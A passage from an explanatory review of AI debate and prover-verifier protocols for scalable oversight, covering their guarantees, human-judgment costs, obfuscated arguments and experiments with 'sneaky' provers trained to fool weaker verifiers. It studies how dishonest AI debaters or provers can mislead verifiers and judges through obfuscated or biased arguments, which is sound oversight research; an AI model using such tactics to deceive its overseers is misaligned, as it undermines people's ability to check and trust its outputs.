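3. If the result is at most Alice's probability, she records "yes", and otherwise "no". Since 0.43 is below 0.75, she records that the study has a flaw.
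4. Bob may stop the debate here if he thinks that her probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people. If the share who answer "yes" is close enough to Alice's figure, she wins, and otherwise Bob does.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

The random numbers stop Alice from stating honest probabilities and then recording whichever answers suit her. The result is random if either side picks its number at random.

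Alice could still shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over a long plan these small errors could add up to a different verdict. To rule this out, the theorem requires the plan to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the verdict can change when the judgments change. A plan M is K-Lipschitz with the oracle O if, for any other oracle O′:

sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

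The left side is the largest change in the probability of a "yes" verdict on any input x. The right side is K times the largest change in the probability of a "yes" to any one question z. If K is 1 and no judgment shifts by more than one percentage point, the verdict must shift by less than one point, so a slight bias in all the judgments can change the verdict only slightly. The condition doesn't protect the verdict against large changes in a judgment. If the answer to one question flips from a certain "no" to a certain "yes", the limit for K = 1 is 100 points, so the verdict may flip too.

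When the plan is K-Lipschitz, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time if the right answer is "yes". If it is "no", an honest Bob limits her to winning at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these rates. The honest side's computing time is proportional to K²T log T, and the number of human judgments is proportional to K². The judge therefore saves effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T.

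Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition in the 2024 version of their paper by comparing two ways to summarize a poll. Small errors in people's answers hardly affect the average, but a single error changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. They argue that asking for a result so sensitive to errors is almost meaningless.

But the condition also excludes some results that people care about. One of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' motivating examples is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose a contract has 100 passages, and the plan approves it only if a randomly chosen person approves each one. The contract always passes if everyone approves of every passage, but it passes only 37% of the time if the approval rate for each passage falls to 99%. A one-point change in each approval rate therefore changes the contract's chance of passing by 63 points,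 so K is at least 63, and K² is far larger than the 100 judgments in the plan.

Redundancy can fix this. If the plan uses the majority view of 101 people on each passage, K falls to between 2 and 3, and the plan contains 10,100 judgments instead of 100.

### Twenty million judgments

The proof gives exact constants for the judge's work. The protocol sets d = ⌈150K⌉, which means 150K rounded up, and if Bob stops the debate, the judge collects r = 192d² log 100 answers. The logarithm must be the natural one for the error bounds in the proof to come out right. For K = 1:

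d = 150

r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

The number is so large because the judge rejects Alice's probability if it differs from the observed share of people who answer "yes" by as little as 1/(4d), which is 1/600 here. If she says 75%, that share must fall between about 74.83% and 75.17%.

At one minute per answer, 19.9 million answers would take about 166 years of full-time work. The answers also have to be independent, so the judge can't keep asking the same few people. All of these answers settle only one step. If a plan needs fewer than 19.9 million human judgments, it would be better to have people carry it out directly. A review of the caffeine literature, for example, would probably need a few thousand. The number of answers required rises with the square of K, to about 2 billion for K = 10.

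Much of this is slack in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, gives the same error bounds with 3.3 million answers, one sixth as many. The proof still works with d = 10K, which lowers the number to about 15,000 for K = 1. But it then guarantees only that an honest Alice wins at least 54% of the time and a dishonest one at most 49%, so the developer would have to repeat the debate many times to tell them apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, using different constants, which they advise readers to trust if they are unsure. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts only oracle queries as time.

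The theorem's "constant" human judgment therefore describes how the number of human answers grows, and that number may still be far too high. In practice, the judge would have to provide those answers only when Bob stops a debate during training. After training, the debaters would still run the protocol but without human judges, and the developer would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected. A developer could also train a program to imitate human raters and collect 20 million answers from it cheaply, but the guarantee would then apply to the program's judgments, including its mistakes. If people nearly always agree on each step, the simpler protocol needs only one answer.

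The debaters must be similarly precise. For K = 1, an honest Alice has to estimate each probability to within one part in 1,200. In the proof, she does this by sampling her own predictions of what people would say, which takes about 50 million simulated answers per step for a plan with 1,000 steps. An AI that could state the probability directly wouldn't need these samples, but it would have to be just as accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such accurate predictions may overestimate the AIs, and they ask whether approximate predictions would be enough.

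Systematic human error is also harder to handle than random disagreement. If 75% of people wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins by predicting 75%, and the protocol treats their mistake as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem in a presentation of the work, because debaters may seek out questions that people systematically get wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments, so even a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript conveys.

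### When the full argument is too long

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This gives up the original hope that debaters could settle a question by exploring a small part of an enormous argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the work, explains that writing out the whole argument may be impractical even when such an argument exists, because an AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that solve a problem in far fewer steps than an argument people could follow.

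Suppose Alice, an AI, can solve a problem in 10,000 steps, and each step takes another 10,000 to explain to a person. The full transcript would have 100 million steps. Alice could instead write only 20,000 by explaining just the step that Bob disputes. She would write out her 10,000 steps, Bob would pick one, and she would expand it into 10,000 steps that a person can judge. Bob would then pick one of those for the judge to check.

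But this shortcut brings obfuscated arguments back. Alice's 10,000 steps may include questions that neither debater can answer. She can guess the answers, and if exactly one guess is wrong, neither side will know which. Bob can't choose a step to expand without working through all 100 million steps, which is the work the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether problems of this kind can be solved. He would challenge Alice to solve related problems that he has constructed so that he already knows the answers. In the RSA-2048 example, he could multiply two large primes of his own and ask her whether the smaller one is above or below some X. If she can't tell, she probably had no basis for her claims about RSA-2048 either. This test works for some kinds of problem but not others. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, also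 expands only part of the argument, but its guarantee covers only claims that can tolerate small errors in their parts.

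## Breaking claims into parts that tolerate small errors

An obfuscated argument defeats Bob because the rules make him say which step is false. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to find one that he has misjudged. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the following procedure:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that her claim is true.
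2. Alice splits the claim into parts. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for each part, which can depend on whether the earlier parts are true.
4. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the whole claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
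5. Alice picks one part, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 with that part as the claim. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true and compares the answer with Bob's probability.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start, proportional on average to the probability Bob assigns to her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the points at stake grow by a fixed factor each round.

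### Betting on a flaw that nobody can find

Take the earlier argument with 100 necessary steps, one of which is false, where neither side can tell which. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and names a direction. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points when the step is true and loses 0.99 points when it is false. On average, this comes to:

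0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

If Alice says that 99% is too high, the gains and losses swap and still cancel out. She can profit only if she knows something about a step that Bob's probability doesn't reflect.

Bob's probabilities have to depend on one another. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being true, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 were true, which contradicts Bob's certainty that the conclusion is false. So he says 99% for the first step, 98% for step 51 if the first 50 are true, and 0% for the last step if all the others are true. Barnes and Christiano introduced conditional answers of this kind in 2020, for a debater who knows that one of two claims is false but not which one.

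In most arguments, Alice will have some idea which steps are shakier than others. The general proof constructs probabilities for Bob that take all her hunches into account. It starts with every combination of answers equally likely, looks for a way Alice's strategy could gain from those probabilities, adjusts them to remove that gain, and repeats. The number of adjustments depends on how many parts there are and how small a gain Bob is willing to leave her, but not on how hard the flaw is to find. Each adjustment uses Alice's own strategy, so Bob needs only enough computing power to run Alice many times, which keeps his computation comparable to hers even when finding the flaw would be intractable.

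The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but developers can't use it to build him because each adjustment requires the correct answers. Training would have to find him some other way. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts in a split, since he needs a probability for every combination of answers. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹. The guarantee is therefore useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

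One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. It would also help to let Bob see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Why a true argument has to be stable

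The reasoning so far holds however the parts support the conclusion, so a lying Alice earns almost nothing even if her argument is delicate. The rules also have to reward an honest Alice, and whether they do depends on how the parts fit together.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The debate has one split, with a reward of 1/16 point at the start, up to 1/4 point at stake in the consistency check, and up to 1 point at the end. If Bob says that the claim is certainly false, he saves the 1/16 point. He must then give probabilities for the papers. If these are accurate, they contradict his earlier figure and he loses 1/4 point.

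To avoid the contradiction, Bob has to deny 17 of the 66 papers, which leaves 49, just short of a majority. If he chooses the 17 at random to spread the error out, his probability for each of the 66 papers is too low by 17/66, or about 26 percentage points, and he loses that much when the judge checks whichever one Alice picks. Either way, he loses about four times what he saved.

He does much better against a true argument that needs all of its 100 steps. He can deny a single random step, which makes the conclusion false but shifts each probability by only one percentage point. He then saves 1/16 of a point and loses 1/100. If each step splits into another 100 necessary steps, he can reduce the loss to 1/10,000. Alice still earns more by being honest than by lying, but the difference soon becomes too small to notice.

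The sensitivity ρ measures how much larger the error in a claim can be than the largest error in its parts. It is about 3.9 for the 66 papers and 100 for the chain of necessary steps. A split with low sensitivity is stable. If the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 of a point. Bob has to keep any profit Alice could make by lying well below this, and the size of his strategy grows with the square of ρ^(d+1), here about 17 million, before counting the other factors.

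A July 2026 revision of the theory corrected a mistake in the definition of stability. The original definition considered only errors that stay small whatever the earlier parts turn out to be, and it required the error in the claim to be smaller than the errors in the parts. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 example, someone who is 90% sure of each part should be about 95% sure of the whole. This requirement makes sense when the errors are independent. If Bob independently denied each of the 66 papers 10% of the time, the majority would fail only about once in 5,000 tries.

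But the rules let Bob coordinate his errors. If he denies 17 random papers together 39% of the time and none the rest of the time, he still denies each paper only 10% of the time, but the majority fails 39% of the time. The corrected definition therefore limits only Bob's overall probability of error on each part and lets him combine the errors however he likes. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 for any split in which the parts matter, because Bob can always deny just enough parts together to reverse the conclusion. Errors can grow at every level, and the rising stakes have to compensate for that growth.

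The protocol's guarantee against lying also holds only on average. Bob's probabilities match the truth across all questions as far as Alice can tell, but they may be badly wrong on a particular one, so an occasional lie can still be rewarded. Bob may also need new probabilities whenever Alice's strategy changes, which is why the guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading. If the average reward is well below 1/ρ^(d+1), the developer can tell that either training has failed or Alice can't find stable arguments.

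### Choosing a part at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtain stronger guarantees for the same class of problems by requiring even less of Bob. Alice splits the claim into parts and answers "yes" or "no" for each, and her answers must lead to the conclusion she has claimed. Bob then either shows that the split is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses immediately, or picks a part, which becomes the next claim. After d levels, the judge checks the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

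In their example, an AI agent has completed a social science project, and Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that two thirds of the published papers support it. If a majority doesn't actually support it, she must be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers, and all of those are among the two thirds she counted as supporting. Bob picks one of these at random, and his chance of picking a false one is at least:

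(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice instead claims that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, being wrong about just one of them would overturn the majority. Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper with one check, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain. He can show that this split is too sensitive by pointing out that an error about any one of the 50 would reverse the conclusion.

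The same calculation works for other majorities of 99 papers:

| Papers Alice counts as supporting | Fewest she must be lying about if the claim is false | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 4% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. She can easily pass the test by exaggerating, but the more papers she lies about, the more likely Bob is to catch her.

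For other ways of combining the parts, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. It equals the corrected version of ρ. Call a group of parts decisive if changing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each part i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, such that the weights in every decisive group add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

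ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every decisive group B

For the 66 papers, every decisive group contains at least 17, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17. Bob then picks each part with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she answered wrongly form a decisive group, because correcting them would give the true conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, without needing to know which answers are wrong.

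The weights matter because some parts can't contain a decisive lie. Picking at random from all 99 papers would catch Alice only 17% of the time, because she already admits that 33 of them don't support her. Chen and colleagues' single-AI protocol for robust computations corresponds to giving every part the same weight. It also needs a description of the whole computation at the start, while Alice can choose her splits as the debate goes along.

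If Bob picks a false part, Alice has to defend a false claim in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d levels, he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false answer that the judge can check. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything over five levels would mean answering 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final questions. With ρ = 4, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 2,400 debates, each ending in one human judgment, are enough to catch it 90% of the time. In general, O(ρ^d log n) debates make the chance of missing a lie negligible for a question of length n.

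Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment here, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion answers. The new protocol takes more of the judge's time but saves the debaters far more time.

Its guarantees hold for each question, not just on average. An honest Alice wins every debate, whatever Bob does, as long as she knows the answers and has a split that passes the test. Bob's method works against any Alice, even one much stronger than he is, and he doesn't need to know her strategy. If they repeat the debate often enough, honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than training toward a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they haven't tested it.

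Bob hardly needs to be an AI, because a program that knows how the parts combine could work out the weights and pick a part at random. Listing every decisive group becomes impractical, though, when a claim is split into many parts with no simple rule, such as a majority vote, for combining them. An AI that recognized a flaw could go straight to it, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this. The new protocol therefore still only covers arguments whose flaws a random search would find, the limit Barnes and Christiano drew in 2020, but it specifies how much work that search takes.

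This assumes that the judge answers the final questions reliably. A judge who errs 5% of the time would rule against an honest Alice in about 120 of the 2,400 debates, while a lie might cause only two or three additional losses. If the errors are independent, asking nine people and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to about 1 in 30,000, which is low enough for the losses caused by a lie to stand out.

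The debaters and the judge must also agree in advance on how the parts support the claim. In the example, they have to accept that an assumption is justified if most of the papers support it. If that rule is wrong, Alice can answer every part truthfully and still reach a false conclusion.

### No protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that ρ^d is close to optimal. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker that can see Alice's entire argument, question her freely and ask for human judgment on any m questions. The proof uses two scenarios. In one, people give the expected answers. In the other, they answer a decisive group of the final questions differently, which reverses the correct conclusion.

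For any checker, there is a group that it is unlikely to ask about. Unless it happens to ask one of those questions, it sees exactly the same thing in both scenarios. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker's chance of accepting the conclusion differs between the scenarios by at most:

m / ρ^d

A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε in both scenarios therefore needs m to be at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d. For ρ = 4, five levels and 90% reliability, this is 820 judgments, compared with about 2,400 for the protocol. The bound holds for every argument whose final questions are all different, not just for the hardest ones. It also counts Bob's own consultations of human judgment, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't violate it even though it needs only one judgment from the judge.

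Splitting a claim into smaller steps doesn't avoid this problem. In the invoice debate, both halves of a block must be right for the total to be right, so each split has a sensitivity of 2. Ten splits have a combined sensitivity of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is the number of invoices. If Bob can't add up the invoices and has to guess which half is wrong, the new protocol is no better than picking an invoice at random.

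The proof assumes that human judgment is a black box whose answers can be learned only by asking. Classical interactive proofs get around similar limits by using the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, but suggest that human judgment might have some weaker structure that a protocol could use. Chen and colleagues show, for example, that if the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a single AI can prove the result of a computation with one query. Any database can be extended into this form, but there is no obvious way to do so for human judgment.

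### Arguments that need every step

Li and colleagues defend the sensitivity limit much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defended the Lipschitz condition. They argue that people should distrust a conclusion that a single wrong judgment would overturn. This argument is reasonable for a literature review, but less convincing for a mathematical proof, a security review or a contract.

In the earlier contract example, all 100 passages must be acceptable. If they all are, an honest Alice has to say so, which gives the split a sensitivity of 100. She immediately loses because the limit is 4. If she falsely says the contract is unacceptable, she has to name a bad passage, and she loses when the judge checks it. Alice therefore has no winning answer for a good contract. If a passage is bad, she can name it, and Bob has only that passage to check, so the sensitivity is 1, which is within the limit.

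The developer can raise the limit to 100, which would require only a few hundred debates for a single split but more than ten billion for five levels of such splits.

Asking more people about each passage doesn't help either, although it did make the contract suitable for doubly-efficient debate. If 101 people vote on each passage, 51 changed votes on any one passage can still reverse the result, and the whole argument's sensitivity rises from 100 to about 198. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving used similar majority votes and reported that an argument is stable if each basic claim has enough independent evidence. But under the corrected definition, which allows for coordinated errors, extra votes on individual steps can't stabilize an argument that needs every step. The conclusion itself needs several lines of support, as the assumption backed by 66 papers has.

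It is unclear how often true conclusions have such support. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, two honest arguments each reached about 30 claims before half of the argument had been written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole. Barnes later suggested that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have made their arguments more stable with more independent lines of evidence.

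Irving points out that a standard algebraic technique can rewrite a delicate problem to have plenty of independent evidence, but the debaters may be unable to answer the new questions this creates. Both protocols therefore also require Alice to know the correct answer to every part.

### Parts that share an error

The sensitivity test counts parts without checking whether they share a source. Suppose all 99 papers support a claim because they rely on the same flawed dataset. The split looks very stable, with a sensitivity of only 2. If the judge can recognize the flaw, Alice's lie is easier to catch because every paper she cites is false. But if the judge checks only each paper's own reasoning, all 99 will pass, and having so many papers gives no protection against the flaw.

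Judges would therefore need to know whether pieces of evidence are independent. They can't tell by checking each piece separately, because independence depends on how the pieces came about. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can judge this accurately, even for three pieces.

Human bias can also make errors correlated. Charlie Steiner, commenting on prover-estimator debate, imagined a judge who finds every claim with a negative tone improbable. Alice could then choose parts for which the judge's answers contradict one another. Bob would lose points for inconsistency if he predicted those answers and for disagreeing with the judge if he stayed consistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue. Irving sees debate as a shortcut for a much longer process in which people check every branch of the argument, so if their biases would corrupt that process, a good shortcut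 may reproduce the wrong result. Irving was particularly worried about using debate to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes called the 2025 work on prover-estimator debate a big accomplishment, but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

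Jacob Pfau asked why the result shouldn't count for more. Perhaps Barnes already thought of obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, or perhaps merely proving that a small Bob exists might have little practical relevance. Barnes answered that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post, and that the problem had always been one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments apart from long, delicate arguments that are true.

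Brown-Cohen and Irving had acknowledged part of this in their announcement, saying that stability was necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe, and that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving also agreed with Barnes's criticism, adding that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation and that the field needed datasets designed to test for it. Pfau suggested asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

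Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Barnes thought there were easy counterexamples to the claim that debaters can usually find such an argument, such as an AI that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples, but that these might be uncommon. The second is a protocol that could detect when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even if the full proof is long and every step matters.

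The October 2026 protocol covers the same class of arguments as the 2025 one, so Barnes's objection applies to it too. It does not account for Bob knowing where a flaw is likely to be, and the lower bound rules out doing much better by consulting human judgment alone. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed an early attempt at this, a test in which Bob sets Alice problems of his own.

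## Training a strong prover against a weak verifier

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier has to find flaws in the prover's argument without the help of a second AI, which it would have in a debate. It learns to do this by training against a prover that is rewarded for a "yes" whether or not the claim is true. What the verifier learns depends heavily on which player commits to a strategy first.

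### Why the verifier has to commit first

A simplified version of a test problem from Anil and colleagues shows why their game guarantees a good protocol only if the verifier commits first. A coin lands heads half the time, and only the prover sees it. The prover's goal is to make the verifier believe the coin landed heads, whatever the result. After tails, the prover can only send a blank message. After heads, it can send either a blank message or a photo of the coin, which it cannot fake. The verifier then states the probability of heads.

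Each player's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to the answer the player wants. The verifier wants the true answer, and the prover wants heads. To keep the losses finite, suppose the verifier never goes below 1% or above 99%. If the prover commits first, its two main options are:

| Prover's strategy | Verifier's best reply | Verifier's average loss | Prover's average loss |
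|---|---|---|---|
| Send the photo after heads | 99% after a photo, 1% after a blank | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| Always send a blank | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The prover does better by always sending blanks, so the verifier ends up ignoring it. If the prover sent photos, the verifier would treat every blank as tails and put the probability of heads at 1%. The verifier's probability of heads averages 50% under both strategies, but the prover's loss at 1% is so large that it prefers a constant 50%.

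Now suppose the verifier moves first and commits to a 99% probability of heads after a photo and 1% after a blank. If the coin lands heads, the prover loses 0.01 if it sends the photo and 4.61 if it sends a blank, so it sends the photo. If the coin lands tails, the prover has no photo to send. The verifier's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01.

The verifier also has to commit to a strategy before it sees the question. If it could choose a new strategy for each question, its best choice would be to always give that question's correct answer, and it would never learn to check anything.

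Real networks are hard to train in this order, because every change to the verifier has to account for the prover's reaction. Anil and colleagues instead trained both networks at the same time, which can also lead to the useless equilibrium where the verifier ignores all messages. They proved that, on a problem like the coin example, simultaneous training still reaches the good protocol from almost any starting point.

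A verifier's accuracy during training can be misleading, since the verifier may have learned to spot a quirk in the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. In the task with the blue plus sign, the verifier still accepted almost no false claims, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them. But the attacks may have missed some false proofs, and the theorem covers only exact equilibria. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches an equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

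### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. Using grade-school math problems with known answers, they tested whether training a prover to write for a weak verifier would also make its solutions easier for people to check, a property they call legibility. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's.

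A single model played two provers, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers. The prover then trained against this verifier until the sneaky solutions were as convincing as the helpful ones. Both models returned to their starting weights before the next round, but the new verifier's training examples included the latest sneaky solutions.

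Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separately trained provers. After the first round, these attacks all failed against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, but a verifier with a thousandth stayed vulnerable until the fifth round. Training became unstable and produced garbled solutions when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Poorly chosen training settings may also explain these two failures.

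The results also depended on the design of the reward. One version put correctness ahead of persuasion by giving a fixed penalty to any wrong solution from the helpful prover and any correct solution from the sneaky prover. The two provers then developed such different styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart. The verifier could score well by recognizing the style, and the sneaky prover did not become consistently harder to train from round to round. The version that worked best penalized every solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not it was correct. By the last round of that version, the small classifier was little better than chance at identifying which prover had written a solution.

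To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. A prover trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate, but its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. When the researchers trained with the game instead, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, people found these solutions about as easy to check as the original model's, and the prover had become much more accurate. But its accuracy had improved only half as much as with training for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

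This experiment is better evidence about honest mistakes than about deception, because the incorrect solutions in the main test came from provers trained to give correct ones. Only an earlier pilot, with ten contractors, included sneaky solutions, and the contractors became worse at spotting the errors in them as the rounds progressed. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the effect is real, the game makes honest solutions easier to check and dishonest ones harder, and people, unlike the verifier, aren't trained on the latest tricks.

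Kirchner and colleagues also proved that a verifier-first equilibrium of their game is equivalent to perfect completeness and soundness. But the proof assumes that the prover could be any function from problems to solutions, and training finds at best an approximate, local equilibrium. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the improvement in human checking, which is a tendency observed on one easy dataset. Rewarding the two provers also requires knowing which answers are correct, a serious limitation for scalable oversight because the developer often lacks an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that legibility might carry over to problems without known answers, but they didn't test this.

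### Separating the answer from the proof

The legibility tax may arise because one model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split these tasks between two models. They train a solver only for correctness. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier, and training penalizes the translator for changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the true answer, tries to make a wrong answer convincing.

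Kim and Lee prove that in any verifier-first equilibrium, the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier accepts the correct ones and no others. Their definition, unlike Kirchner and colleagues', doesn't require the prover to be right every time. If the solver makes a mistake, the translator passes it on and the verifier should reject it.

On grade-school math problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same base models reached only 22.3%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have held it back. The method almost guarantees that translation preserves accuracy, because the translator copies the solver's answer. It is less clear that the translations are easier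 to check. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and more structured, but didn't test them on people.

### Average errors and worst cases

Anil and colleagues' theorem, which equates valid protocols with equilibria, assumes that some verifier never makes a mistake. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this equivalence can fail in either direction when even a good verifier has to rely on chance and sometimes errs.

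The game uses average losses, which is a problem because soundness is about the worst case. Suppose a verifier faces one of 1,000 equally likely false claims. Verifier A accepts each of them 5% of the time. Verifier B always rejects 990 of them and always accepts the other ten. B makes fewer errors on average, 1% against 5%, so ordinary training would favor it. But a prover that defends one of those ten claims will always win, so B isn't sound.

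Hammond and Adam-Day therefore score both players on the worst case. With ε_c and ε_s again as the verifier's highest error rates on true and false claims, the players try to minimize these losses:

verifier's loss = ε_c + ε_s

prover's loss = ε_c − ε_s

They prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of this game with the verifier as leader. The equilibrium only needs to be approximate because a valid protocol may make errors, as long as its two error rates add up to less than 1.

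Such an equilibrium gives the verifier a worst-case guarantee, but only if training finds it. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on a limited set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this also controls the worst case if the worst case among the examples resembles the worst case overall, and if a verifier that does well on average also does nearly as well as possible on the hardest example. Another option is to add an AI that searches for the claims on which the verifier does worst. This preserves the equilibria, but only if the searcher can produce any possible claim.

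Hammond and Adam-Day also let the verifier ask questions, which greatly increases the range of problems that a single prover can help with:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message | NP |
| Debate | Two, on opposite sides | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several rounds | PSPACE |
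| Version with two provers | Two, on the same side | Several rounds | NEXP |

NEXP is a larger class, in which proofs may be exponentially long. The verifier can check them by questioning two provers that cannot communicate and comparing their answers, much as a detective questions two suspects separately.

In one experiment, the players had to decide whether two small graphs (networks of about ten points) were the same apart from how the points were labeled. With the single-prover protocol, the verifier learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly. It could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for a similar point in the other. The other protocols brought no improvement. The verifier can't ask questions in Anil and colleagues' game, and a verifier with two provers has more trouble learning this strategy.

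In a harder experiment, the verifier had to judge whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier during eight rounds of training. All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and the two versions of neural interactive proofs gained the most accuracy, around 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts. Most protocols reduced this number, and the version with two cooperating provers reduced it the most.

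Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from a badly trained baseline. The original training kept only examples that the verifier judged correctly, which made the solo verifier and the debate judge reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answers, the solo verifier's average accuracy rose considerably, while that of the protocols changed little. The worst-case results improved for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. These are observed tendencies, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety. They add that the game trains a powerful AI to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could also work on people.

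### Verifiers that people write

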